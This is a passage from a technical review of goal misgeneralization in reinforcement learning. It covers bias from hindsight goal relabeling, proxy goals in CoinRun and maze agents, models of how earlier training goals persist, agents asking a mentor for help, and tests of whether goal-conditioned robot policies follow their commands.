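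Blier and Ollivier also proposed an unbiased algorithm, δ-DQN, which learned in both of these environments. However, it could not learn to push a cube with a robot arm, which relabeling handled easily. Its updates avoid the bias but vary much more from sample to sample.

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, interpret relabeling as a form of imitation, in which the policy learns from its own successes. They combine an imitation objective with another objective, the expected number of steps to the goal:

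Σ_Δ γ^Δ p(Δ) Δ / Σ_Δ γ^Δ p(Δ),

where p(Δ) is the probability of being at the goal after Δ further steps. Dividing by the sum in the denominator removes the overall chance of success. The jump scores 0 and the detour 2, so on this objective alone the jump would be better even if it succeeded once in a million tries.

### Correcting for lucky outcomes

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados et al., 2022) calls the problem survivorship bias and corrects it with importance sampling, which gives more weight to outcomes that are too rare in the data. Let q(g | s, a) be the probability that relabeling picks g after action a in state s, and q(g | s′) the same probability once the next state s′ is known. Among relabeled samples with goal g, s′ occurs q(g | s′) / q(g | s, a) times as often as it should. For the jump, a successful landing makes the label g certain, so successes are 1/0.2 = 5 times too common.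 Failures are missing from these samples altogether, so reweighting cannot restore them.

USHER therefore mixes in goals drawn uniformly from the goal space, without regard to the outcome. If these make up a share α of the data for g, the correct weight is

W = q(g | s, a) / [α q(g | s, a) + (1 − α) q(g | s′)].

With α = 0.5, 60% of the jumps in the mixed data for g are successes. Weighting each success by 1/3 and each failure by 2 gives 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which are the true probabilities of success and failure.

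In practice, a neural network has to learn the probabilities q, and large weights make training unstable. Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by limiting the weights to a range of about 1/1.3 to 1.3. In the jump example, this would lower the estimate from the mixed data from 0.60 without weights to 0.47, which is still far from 0.20. A wider range would reduce the bias but make the updates noisier.

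They compared USHER with ordinary relabeling in several environments where luck mattered:

| Environment | Source of chance | Ordinary relabeling | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a short and a long path | 75% chance of getting stuck in a risky area | Takes the short path | Takes the long path |
| Car at a traffic light | Random starting color | Runs the red light | Waits |
| Ball-throwing robot | 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
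| Wheeled robot in simulation | Short path may be blocked | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
| Physical wheeled robot | Short path may be blocked | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

When the short path was blocked, the wheeled robot trained with ordinary relabeling repeatedly drove into the obstacle. When trained with USHER, it hit the obstacle once and then went around. The physical test is weaker evidence than the simulations because it had few trials and the robot replayed actions computed in simulation without adjusting them as it moved. On three deterministic robot-arm tasks, USHER did as well as ordinary relabeling, but each USHER update took about 2.5 times as many network evaluations.

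USHER's guarantee assumes that the state contains everything that affects the next step. The throwing task violated this assumption because the wind stayed the same throughout an episode, and USHER underestimated returns on that task. Schramm and colleagues also reject an earlier method, Bias-Corrected HER, because its derivation assumes that the next state is independent of the label, which is false for hindsight goals because they come from what happened next.

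### Correcting for actions meant for another goal

Some other methods presented as reducing hindsight bias address a different problem. In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) object that relabeling treats an action as if the policy would also have chosen it for the new goal, which may be unlikely. ARCHER compensates by making hindsight rewards larger than real ones. With rewards of −1 and 0, for example, it might halve the penalty in relabeled copies.

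Lanka and Wu tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a two-jointed arm had to put its tip on a target, and in the other it had to flick a spinner into position. Policies learned faster with larger hindsight rewards and slower with smaller ones. This held for positive and negative rewards and both the "final" and "future" strategies, though ordinary relabeling sometimes caught up later.

A policy can learn faster and still misjudge its odds of success. In the jump example with half the commands kept, suppose ARCHER multiplies real rewards by 0.5 and hindsight rewards by 2. The estimates for both routes rise by a factor of 1.25, to 0.42 and 0.96. Because the factor is the same for both, ARCHER could not have corrected the estimates if they had ranked the routes in the wrong order.

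Multi-step methods have a similar problem. The ordinary update passes a reward back one step at a time. Multi-step hindsight experience replay (MHER) speeds this up by adding the rewards from n recorded steps before using Q to estimate the rest. But the policy may have taken the later steps for another goal, and they may be poor choices for the new one, so the target can be wrong even in a deterministic environment.

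Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, divide this error into "shooting" bias, which builds up on the way to the goal, and "shifting" bias, which builds up at the goal, where the robot has to stay and errors can feed back into the same estimates. Their algorithm, BR-MHER, reduces shifting bias by ending the multi-step sum at the first goal state. To reduce shooting bias, it gives targets above the current estimate three times as much weight as targets below it, since a high target may come from a better sequence of actions.

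In tests on six simulated robot tasks with n = 7 and two grid worlds with n = 10, BR-MHER had a higher success rate than one-step relabeling in four of the eight tasks and an equal one in the rest. In the puck-sliding task, it did slightly worse than a multi-step method without the extra weighting. The robot cannot affect the puck after hitting it, so high targets there were more likely to be estimation errors than signs of better actions.

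Wu and Chen deliberately used only deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, their weighting would add to the bias of relabeling, because a lucky outcome also produces a high target. The weighting would raise the estimate for the jump from 0.20 to 0.43 even if every label were the original command.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can correct for the changed goal more exactly by multiplying the ratios π(a | s, g′) / π(a | s, g) for every step up to the current one. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this with robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. The median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6% of the products rounded to zero. The paper therefore uses only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94, and accepts some bias. Even exact ratios compare only the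 policy's choices under two instructions, so they cannot restore failed attempts that never received the label g. Blier and Ollivier list hindsight policy gradients among the methods with a similar bias toward lucky outcomes.

### Is this goal misgeneralization?

The jumping policy resembles goal misgeneralization because it moves competently but seems to pursue "g if lucky" instead of reaching g as reliably as possible. However, it does this without any distribution shift. It already loses 0.53 of the available return in training, where a policy that misgeneralizes has learned to do well. The error lies in which outcomes the program stores under each goal, not in the reward specification, since the code gives the right reward for every recorded step.

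It is also doubtful that "g if lucky" is a different goal. The robot behaves like an agent that wants to reach g but misjudges the odds, or like an impatient agent that knows the odds, since the jump really would be better with a discount factor below 0.47. If the command changes, the robot tries to reach the new target instead. An experimenter who only recorded where the robot ended up could miss this. Because 80% of the jumps end in the pit, Langosco and colleagues' calculation, with one candidate goal per square, could identify the pit as the most plausible goal.

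Failures are harder to classify when training is nearly deterministic and deployment is not. Suppose the jump succeeds 99% of the time in training. The relabeled estimate of 1.0 is then almost correct, and jumping is the right choice. If wind lowers the success rate to 20% in deployment, the policy keeps jumping and loses 0.53. A policy trained only on original commands would also have learned to jump, so relabeling did not cause this failure. In a simulated car task, Schramm and colleagues likewise found that ordinary relabeling worked well with little noise and overestimated returns more as the noise increased.

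Relabeling does matter if the policy can observe the wind and some training episodes are windy. Suppose the jump always succeeds in calm weather but only 20% of the time in wind, and 2% of training episodes are windy. If the program uses only achieved goals as labels, the policy learns to jump in all weather and loses an average of 0.53 per windy episode. Its average loss in training is 0.02 × 0.53, or about 0.01, which is easy to overlook. If 90% of episodes in deployment are windy, the average loss rises to about 0.48.

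The cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues show the same pattern, but their remedy of training more often on the revealing situations would not help here. Even if an adversary chose only windy episodes, the failed jumps would still not be labeled g.

It therefore seems better to call this a failure to learn the right odds, even when it first becomes visible after a distribution shift. Retraining on the same episodes with their original commands can help tell the two apart. If the robot then takes the detour in windy weather, the labels caused the failure. If a robot still heads for a red lamp after the same retraining, its episodes probably contained too little evidence that the lamp was not the goal.

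## Experiments on agents that are never told the goal

The agents in the following experiments learned proxy goals even though their rewards were correct. Their policies took no goal as input, so they had to learn the task from rewards alone. They were trained without hindsight relabeling, a learned goal space or a distance-based reward, so none of these techniques is necessary for goal misgeneralization. Their failures are also the baseline for judging whether telling an agent the goal helps.

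### The coin at the end of the level

The first demonstrations, by Langosco and colleagues, used video games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to touch a coin, which earns a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The experimenters then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

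Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level, although no training level had a coin in the first 80%. This much variation was probably enough because an agent that just ran to the wall would have missed many coins in training.

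In the original levels, "run right" and "get to the wall" are the same goal. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Their training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. But the actor went through the wall and kept running right all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

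### Cheese, keys and trees

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to control a mouse in a maze, with cheese always in the top right corner, and it too kept going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often when it could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the cheese is never far from the corner, an agent loses little by heading there first and looking for the cheese once it gets close.

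Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents, trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was correct 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was correct 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The agent thus seems to have had two goals, with the layout of the maze influencing which one it pursued.

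About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced this activity with values recorded in another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network often sent the mouse toward the corresponding square, somewhat like a command, although the network had no input for commands. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, so the old proxy still restricted where the mouse would go.

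In Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detours alone do little harm, since with a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of the remaining reward by about 10%. But the game also displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those while a chest stayed closed.

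An agent can also cause the distribution shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained one to chop trees in a small grid world that never reset. The agent got a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped, and new trees grew more slowly when fewer were left. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience fit both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

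### An example that nobody designed

Experimenters built most of these environments to produce goal misgeneralization, so the results are little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their examples. An exception is the agent that followed its partner through the colored spheres. Other researchers had trained it to learn from demonstrations and had not set out to give it a wrong goal.

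The correct order of the spheres changed from episode to episode. In training, the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent earned reward only for its own visits, not for following the partner. However, a secondary training objective required it to predict the partner's relative position, which may have made the partner more important to it. With the partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent scored far worse than a random policy. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake, but distrusting the partner had presumably never increased its reward in training.

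The partner's route indicates which order the agent should follow, much as a command would. The agent used this information competently but failed because the route no longer matched the reward. In goal-conditioned training, the reward code uses the command itself, so this mismatch cannot occur. A goal-conditioned policy can still pursue the wrong goal for a command, or act the same way whatever the command is.

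### Training on two goals in sequence

Brown and Young tried to predict which objects an agent would pursue from the goals it was trained on. Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid with one goal object, which was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. These 96 two-stage agents and the original 12 made 108. Another 190 agents trained with distractors, which were objects that did not affect the reward.

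For the two-object test mazes, four colors and six shapes, including a color and two shapes that had never served as goals, gave 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs. To find out whether an agent's choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, like the rating of a chess player, and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

One score per object can fit the data only if the preferences are roughly transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C usually also prefers A to C. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers all 298 agents, not just the 108 in the main analysis.

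Nothing in training required such consistency. But this consistency doesn't prove that the agents valued the objects, because an agent that headed for whatever its network detected most easily would also have consistent preferences. Most objects also scored lower than the option of reaching neither, and the scores don't show whether an agent that reached neither was ignoring both objects or had lost its competence.

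Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another color still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. More generally, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher in these agents than in comparable agents trained on something else. Existing goals also inhibited new ones. If an agent had already learned to seek a red object, later training on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red. It valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

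Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that they call latent policy gradients. Each object has a list of features φ, and its value to the agent is

V = φ · S w,

where w is a list of ten numbers that training changes and S is a matrix describing how easily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others. With objects a and b in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a is

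e^(V_a) / (1 + e^(V_a) + e^(V_b)),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To predict an agent's preferences, the model simulates its training by adjusting w step by step, so that the probability of reaching the training goal rises. A second term, with weight τ, favors less certain choices and stops the value of the goal from growing forever. If there is no distractor and training runs long enough, the value ends at 1/τ, and the whole stage amounts to a single update:

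w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − V_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Each stage therefore closes the gap between the goal's current value and 1/τ, and divides the increase among the goal's features. The fitted τ was about 0.7, which makes 1/τ about 1.4. Suppose for simplicity that all features are equally easy to learn, none are confused, and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to the cross shape. An agent that has already trained on a red diamond starts with 0.7 for red, so only 0.7 remains to be divided:

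| Training goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The simplified model reproduces both persistence and inhibition. It also implies that order matters only when the two goals share a feature, which is what Brown and Young observed.

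The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared across all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs when the outcomes included reaching neither object, and in 79.03% when only episodes that reached an object counted. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but overfitting seems slight. The average error, measured by KL divergence (zero for perfect predictions), was 0.151 on these data and 0.153 on training sequences left out of the fit. Predicting all three outcomes with equal probability gave an error of 0.368. A version that ignored the first stage did worse than the full model, with an error of 0.204, while one that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well. So knowing which goals an agent has trained on helps predict its preferences far more than knowing their order.

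Old goals could persist partly because the second stage did little to remove them. Without distractors, the mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent that still preferred blue diamonds lost no reward. Goal-conditioned training that puts both objects in the maze and varies the command would penalize an agent for going to the wrong one.

### Color or shape

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This preference for color conflicts with Brown and Young's results, in which shape usually influenced the agents more than color did.

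In the earlier experiment, the agent often could not see the line because the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked 100 levels and found that shrinking the images erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of a preference for color, since the gem may often have been the only visible object.

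They repeated the experiment in mazes of 5 × 5 squares, with pure colors and both objects clearly visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on 1,000 mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

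Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this difference to how computers store color. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the red channel cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. They suggest that agents relying on the green channel prefer the green line. But the yellow gem is just as bright in that channel, so these agents must choose the line for some other reason, possibly its shape.

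A further test with black backgrounds partly supports the explanation, since an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. It is harder to explain why agents trained on a red line against a black background split about evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. Only one channel contained the line during training, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization.

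Differences in visibility could also explain why shape did better in 2026. In the original maze, a visible line or gem covered only one to four pixels of the network's input image. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object had a 16 × 16 pixel square, which makes its shape much easier to recognize. Their black objects were also the same color as the walls. However, no experiment here varied resolution alone, and the networks and backgrounds differed too.

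Shape did not always win in 2026 either. Brown and Young's fitted model gives each feature a strength, with higher numbers for features that drive generalization more:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. The outcome therefore depends on the particular shape and color, and on how they appear in the image.

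Researchers can investigate such causes in small mazes because training takes little compute. A run in the simplified maze took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train more than 1,000 agents. Among 512 that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experiment with ten agents would probably have missed this behavior. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Since the seed alone can change what an agent prefers, their individual examples are less reliable than their averages.

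The maze experiments cannot show how often larger systems would learn a proxy, because the experimenters created the ambiguity and details such as wall color can change the result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful general features, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences for color or shape.

### Asking a supervisor for help

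An agent with the wrong goal might still do well if it asked for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. At each step where the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the action. The first agent asked when it was uncertain what to do, and the paper compared five measures of that uncertainty, such as the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Across 1,000 levels, the agent collected more coins with each of the five measures than it did without help, even when it asked rarely.

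However, the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin. Uncertainty about actions is a better sign of lost competence than of a wrong goal, because an agent competently pursuing a proxy has little reason to be uncertain. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which looked for unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network. It did better than the uncertainty measures, especially when it used the network's activity. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector, probably because many requests came early enough for the supervisor to guide the agent to the coin.

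To see how much room for improvement remained, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The program that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other, which received only the first agent's internal activity, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, often near ledges, where a jump could carry the agent over a coin. Both programs collected more coins than the supervisor alone, but they need training on situations that a designer usually cannot foresee.

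Trinh and colleagues suggest that the CoinRun agent's network did not represent the coin at all. The cheese-seeking network did represent the cheese, perhaps because of how the agents were trained. The cheese moved around within its region, so the mouse had to locate it, whereas the CoinRun agent could always find the coin by running right.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, the same team later compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask for help (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025). No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Their version of CoinRun changed the levels' difficulty but not the coin's position, so it did not test for the same wrong goal. In 15 of the 19 environments, programs trained on the test conditions did better with the raw observations than with only the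 agent's internal features or action probabilities. A monitor for goal misgeneralization probably needs access to the raw observations, since the agent's network may have discarded information about the object that matters.

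## Experiments on agents that are told the goal

A command removes ambiguity only if it can distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studied a simple environment where explicit conditioning could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice of one over another was often inexplicable.

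Dorn and colleagues propose implicit goal conditioning as a possible explanation. In their account, subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, so the policy in effect receives one command from the user and another from its surroundings. Suppose a command in the box-pushing maze can name a color but not a shape. A robot told "red" might push the box to a red lamp in narrow mazes and to a red flag in wide ones, although nobody intended the width to matter.

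If the hypothesis is right and features of the scene select the goal, an agent restarted in the same scene should usually choose the same goal, and changing one feature should sometimes change its choice, whereas a random choice should vary between restarts. The cheese-seeking mouse studied by Mini and colleagues had no goal input, but distances in the maze partly predicted whether it went to the cheese or the corner, so features of the surroundings can affect which goal an agent pursues.

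### Richer descriptions of the task

If ambiguity comes from commands that say too little, more detailed commands might help. Starace argues for this in a thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, whose example instructions include "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". The argument starts from causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the true cause for the cause itself. Starace expects this to produce goal misgeneralization when the accompanying feature is easier to learn. Possible remedies include intervening on the data to find the true cause and varying the training data. Starace prefers to describe the task more fully, because varied data may leave a correlation intact if nobody knows it exists.

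The thesis measures the content of a description by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is larger when the description is harder to predict. Let N be the task that the user has in mind, N_R a reward that expresses it and N_L a sentence that expresses it. Starace expects

H(N_R) < H(N_L) ≤ H(N).

A reward is a single number, so many different tasks can produce the same rewards in training. Describing the goal in a sentence can help distinguish these tasks by naming objects, relations and exceptions, although people still leave things out.

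Entropy is an imperfect measure of this because it also counts variation that has nothing to do with the task. If there is only one possible task and users word it in two equally common ways, H(N) is 0 but H(N_L) is one bit. A more serious problem is that the policy has to learn what the words mean. The sentence "push the box to the northeast corner, whether or not there is a lamp" describes the task exactly, but if the target is beside the red lamp in every training maze, a policy can still earn full reward by pushing the box to the lamp.

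An early experiment shows that a network's biases can affect how an agent interprets an ambiguous word. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), an agent received an instruction word in a room with two objects and earned reward for choosing the one that matched. In the test, one object matched the instruction in shape and the other in color. The experimenters measured bias by scoring each choice of shape as +10 and each choice of color as −10, then averaging over 1,000 episodes. An agent that had learned eight shape words and eight color words became biased toward color, which the paper attributes to the design of the network. Neither choice was wrong, since the instruction was ambiguous, but if a user had meant the shape, the agent would have competently gone to the wrong object.

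### Whether the policy uses its command

In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) measure the information a command adds to the state as the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S). This is the average amount by which knowing the goal G reduces uncertainty about the action A when the state S is already known.

For example, a robot might stand at a junction in a maze with four dead ends, one of which contains a lamp. Each dead end requires a different first move, and the robot always makes the correct one. If the commands are uniformly random, the command provides 2 bits of information about the move. If the command always names the dead end with the lamp, it provides none, no matter how detailed the wording is. If the command is random in one episode out of ten and names the lamp's dead end in the rest, it provides about 0.5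 bits.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how strongly trained policies responded to small changes in the goal and in the state. For a policy with mean action μ(s, g), these responses are the derivatives ∂μ/∂g and ∂μ/∂s, and the goal's share of their combined size indicates how much the policy relies on the goal. When the researchers replaced some training goals with unrelated states from the dataset, the goal's share fell. Every algorithm they tried also succeeded less often, even though a planner supplied only nearby goals during the tests. Relabeling with more distant goals also shifted sensitivity from the goal to the state.

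Low sensitivity to the goal seems to partly cause the poor performance, since penalizing sensitivity to the state modestly improved success on simpler tasks. The penalties did not work well in complex environments with several objects. High sensitivity to the goal does not prove that a policy has learned the right goal, since a policy that matches the wrong feature of a goal picture also responds strongly to a new picture.

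A more direct test is to give a trained policy a false command. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with policies that receive a learned direction toward the goal. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated wheeled robot reached its goal in 45.8% of attempts with the correct direction and in 0.2% with the direction reversed. In a puck-pushing task, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often.

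These policies clearly used the signal, but the drop in success at the original goal does not show where the robots went instead. A robot that competently followed the false command would have reached a different place, and counting arrivals there would have been stronger evidence of control than counting failures to reach the original goal.

*EVOKE* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing agents that pursue the wrong goal from agents that have lost competence. It tested agents on 812 pairs of goals, constructed from 134 games that they had not seen in training. The two goals in a pair shared the same state, history and available actions, but no action made progress toward both. An agent solved a pair only if it ranked a useful action first under each goal. If an agent chose an action that was right for the other goal, the paper calls this a habitual error.

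A policy that ignored the goal would rank the actions identically for both goals, so it could never solve a pair. It could still get half of its decisions right by always choosing an action that suited one of the two goals. The experiment's starting policy solved 19.5% of the pairs, so it made some use of the goal, but more than half of its errors were habitual, far more than chance would produce. Random choice solves only 0.3% of pairs, which suggests that a random action is useful for each goal only about one time in 18.

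Training on data with changed goals more than doubled the share of solved pairs. With the full method, which also trains the agent to rank useful actions above others, habitual errors fell to 6.4% of decisions, 4.3 percentage points lower than with supervised fine-tuning on positive examples. However, the test covers single decisions, and an agent that takes one wrong step may still correct itself later.

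### Goals outside the training range

Many experiments test agents on goals from a region that the training goals did not cover. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms to push an object, or to pick it up and place it, with every goal in one quadrant of the workspace. They then tested the arms on goals from the whole workspace. Both methods they compared had lower success rates than when trained on goals from the whole workspace.

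One of these methods was ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to recognize which states are likely to follow an action. The other added rotational symmetry to the networks, so that rotating the state and the goal by an angle ρ rotates the horizontal part of the action by the same angle:

π(ρs, ρg) = ρ π(s, g).

The symmetric version did better and varied less between training runs. The constraint also rules out some proxies, such as "always push toward the top right", which violates the equation because the push would not rotate with the scene. But "always push away from the center" satisfies the equation, so a symmetric policy could still ignore its command.

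The success rates that Tangri and colleagues report for this test fit several explanations. About a quarter of the test goals lay in the training quadrant, so a policy that always succeeded there and always failed elsewhere would succeed about 25% of the time. In the other three quadrants, it might push the object to a familiar goal, stop at the edge of the familiar region, or lose control of the object. All three failures would produce the same success rate, but only the first is clearly goal misgeneralization.

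*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) plots the paths of agents trained on a fixed dataset to move a point to a commanded position on a plane. The training goals and trajectories were mainly in the upper half of a circle, and the test goals lay all around it. One method, CQL+HER, is designed to give low value estimates to actions missing from the data. With clean expert data, its paths stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half. Another, DDPG+HER, overestimated the value of unfamiliar actions and produced odd trajectories.

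The first failure looks more like sticking to familiar goals and the second more like lost competence. A success rate alone would not have revealed this difference. Yang and colleagues attribute the first failure to the pessimistic value estimates. It would be goal misgeneralization if the point competently went to some familiar position, but staying in the upper half is weaker evidence, because the policy may just have avoided the moves it needed.

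Their larger benchmark included 17 robot tasks with unfamiliar goals or starting positions. In one group, the robot had to pick up an object and take it to a target, and the training data covered only the right side of the workspace. The experimenters varied the object's side and the target's side separately. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the nine methods. GoFAR and GOAT(τ) both imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better. GOAT(τ), a version of Yang and colleagues' proposed method, also gives more weight to cases where its value estimates are uncertain.

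| Object starts | Target | GoFAR | DDPG+HER | GOAT(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56.9 | 40.4 | 96.5 |
| Right | Left | 9.3 | 52.7 | 87.9 |
| Left | Right | 51.1 | 9.8 | 91.4 |
| Left | Left | 6.0 | 26.4 | 87.6 |

GoFAR could still pick up an object on the unfamiliar side, since it did almost as well with objects there when the target was on the right. It failed mainly when the target was on the left, so a general loss of skill on the left side is unlikely to explain its failures. The results do not show whether GoFAR took the object to a target on the right, dropped it on the way or never picked it up. DDPG+HER had more trouble when the object started on the unfamiliar side, though its results varied widely between runs.

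An unfamiliar goal can also disrupt a skill that seems unrelated to it. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) trained real robots to imitate human demonstrations of two tasks: putting a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube in a 32-hole rack. The goal was the position of the plate or tube. A standard goal-conditioned policy succeeded in 86% of mug trials and 83% of pipette trials with familiar goals, but in only 18% of trials on each task with unfamiliar ones.

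In both tasks the policy often failed to grasp the object, although only the plate or tube had moved from its position in training. This is a capability failure, and it occurred before the robot could have gone to a wrong target. The policy may have failed because the network processes the goal together with the camera images, so an unfamiliar goal can disturb every action, not just the final ones.

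Jung and colleagues also scored partial progress on a scale from 0 to 100, giving credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and placing. The standard policy averaged 35 on the mug task and 61 on the pipette task. If successful trials score 100, the failed ones averaged about 21 and 52, so the policy got much further in its failed pipette trials even though the two success rates were equal. The score measures progress only toward the commanded goal, so a robot that skillfully inserted the pipette into the wrong hole would get credit for lifting it but not for the insertion.

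### Measuring the distance to familiar goals

To find out whether a policy went to a familiar goal, an experimenter can record the final state s_T and compare two distances. With m(s_T) as the achieved goal, g as the commanded goal and G_train as the set of training goals, these are

d_command = d(m(s_T), g) and d_familiar = min_{g′∈G_train} d(m(s_T), g′).

A final position far from the commanded goal but close to a training goal suggests that the policy went to a familiar goal. But an object that starts in the training region and never moves gives the same result, so the experimenter also needs to measure the distance from the starting position.

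For example, suppose the workspace is a 30-centimeter square centered on (0, 0), and the training goals fill the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. The object starts at (3, 6) and the command is (−12, 9). The table shows five possible outcomes, with distances in centimeters.

| Final position | To command | To nearest familiar goal | From start | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
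| (−11, 8) | 1.4 | 11.0 | 14.1 | Success |
| (12, 9) | 24.0 | 0 | 9.5 | Went to a familiar goal |
| (0, 9) | 12.0 | 0 | 4.2 | Stopped at the edge of the familiar region |
| (3, 6) | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | Did not move the object |
| (−6, −10) | 19.9 | 11.7 | 18.4 | Lost control of the object |

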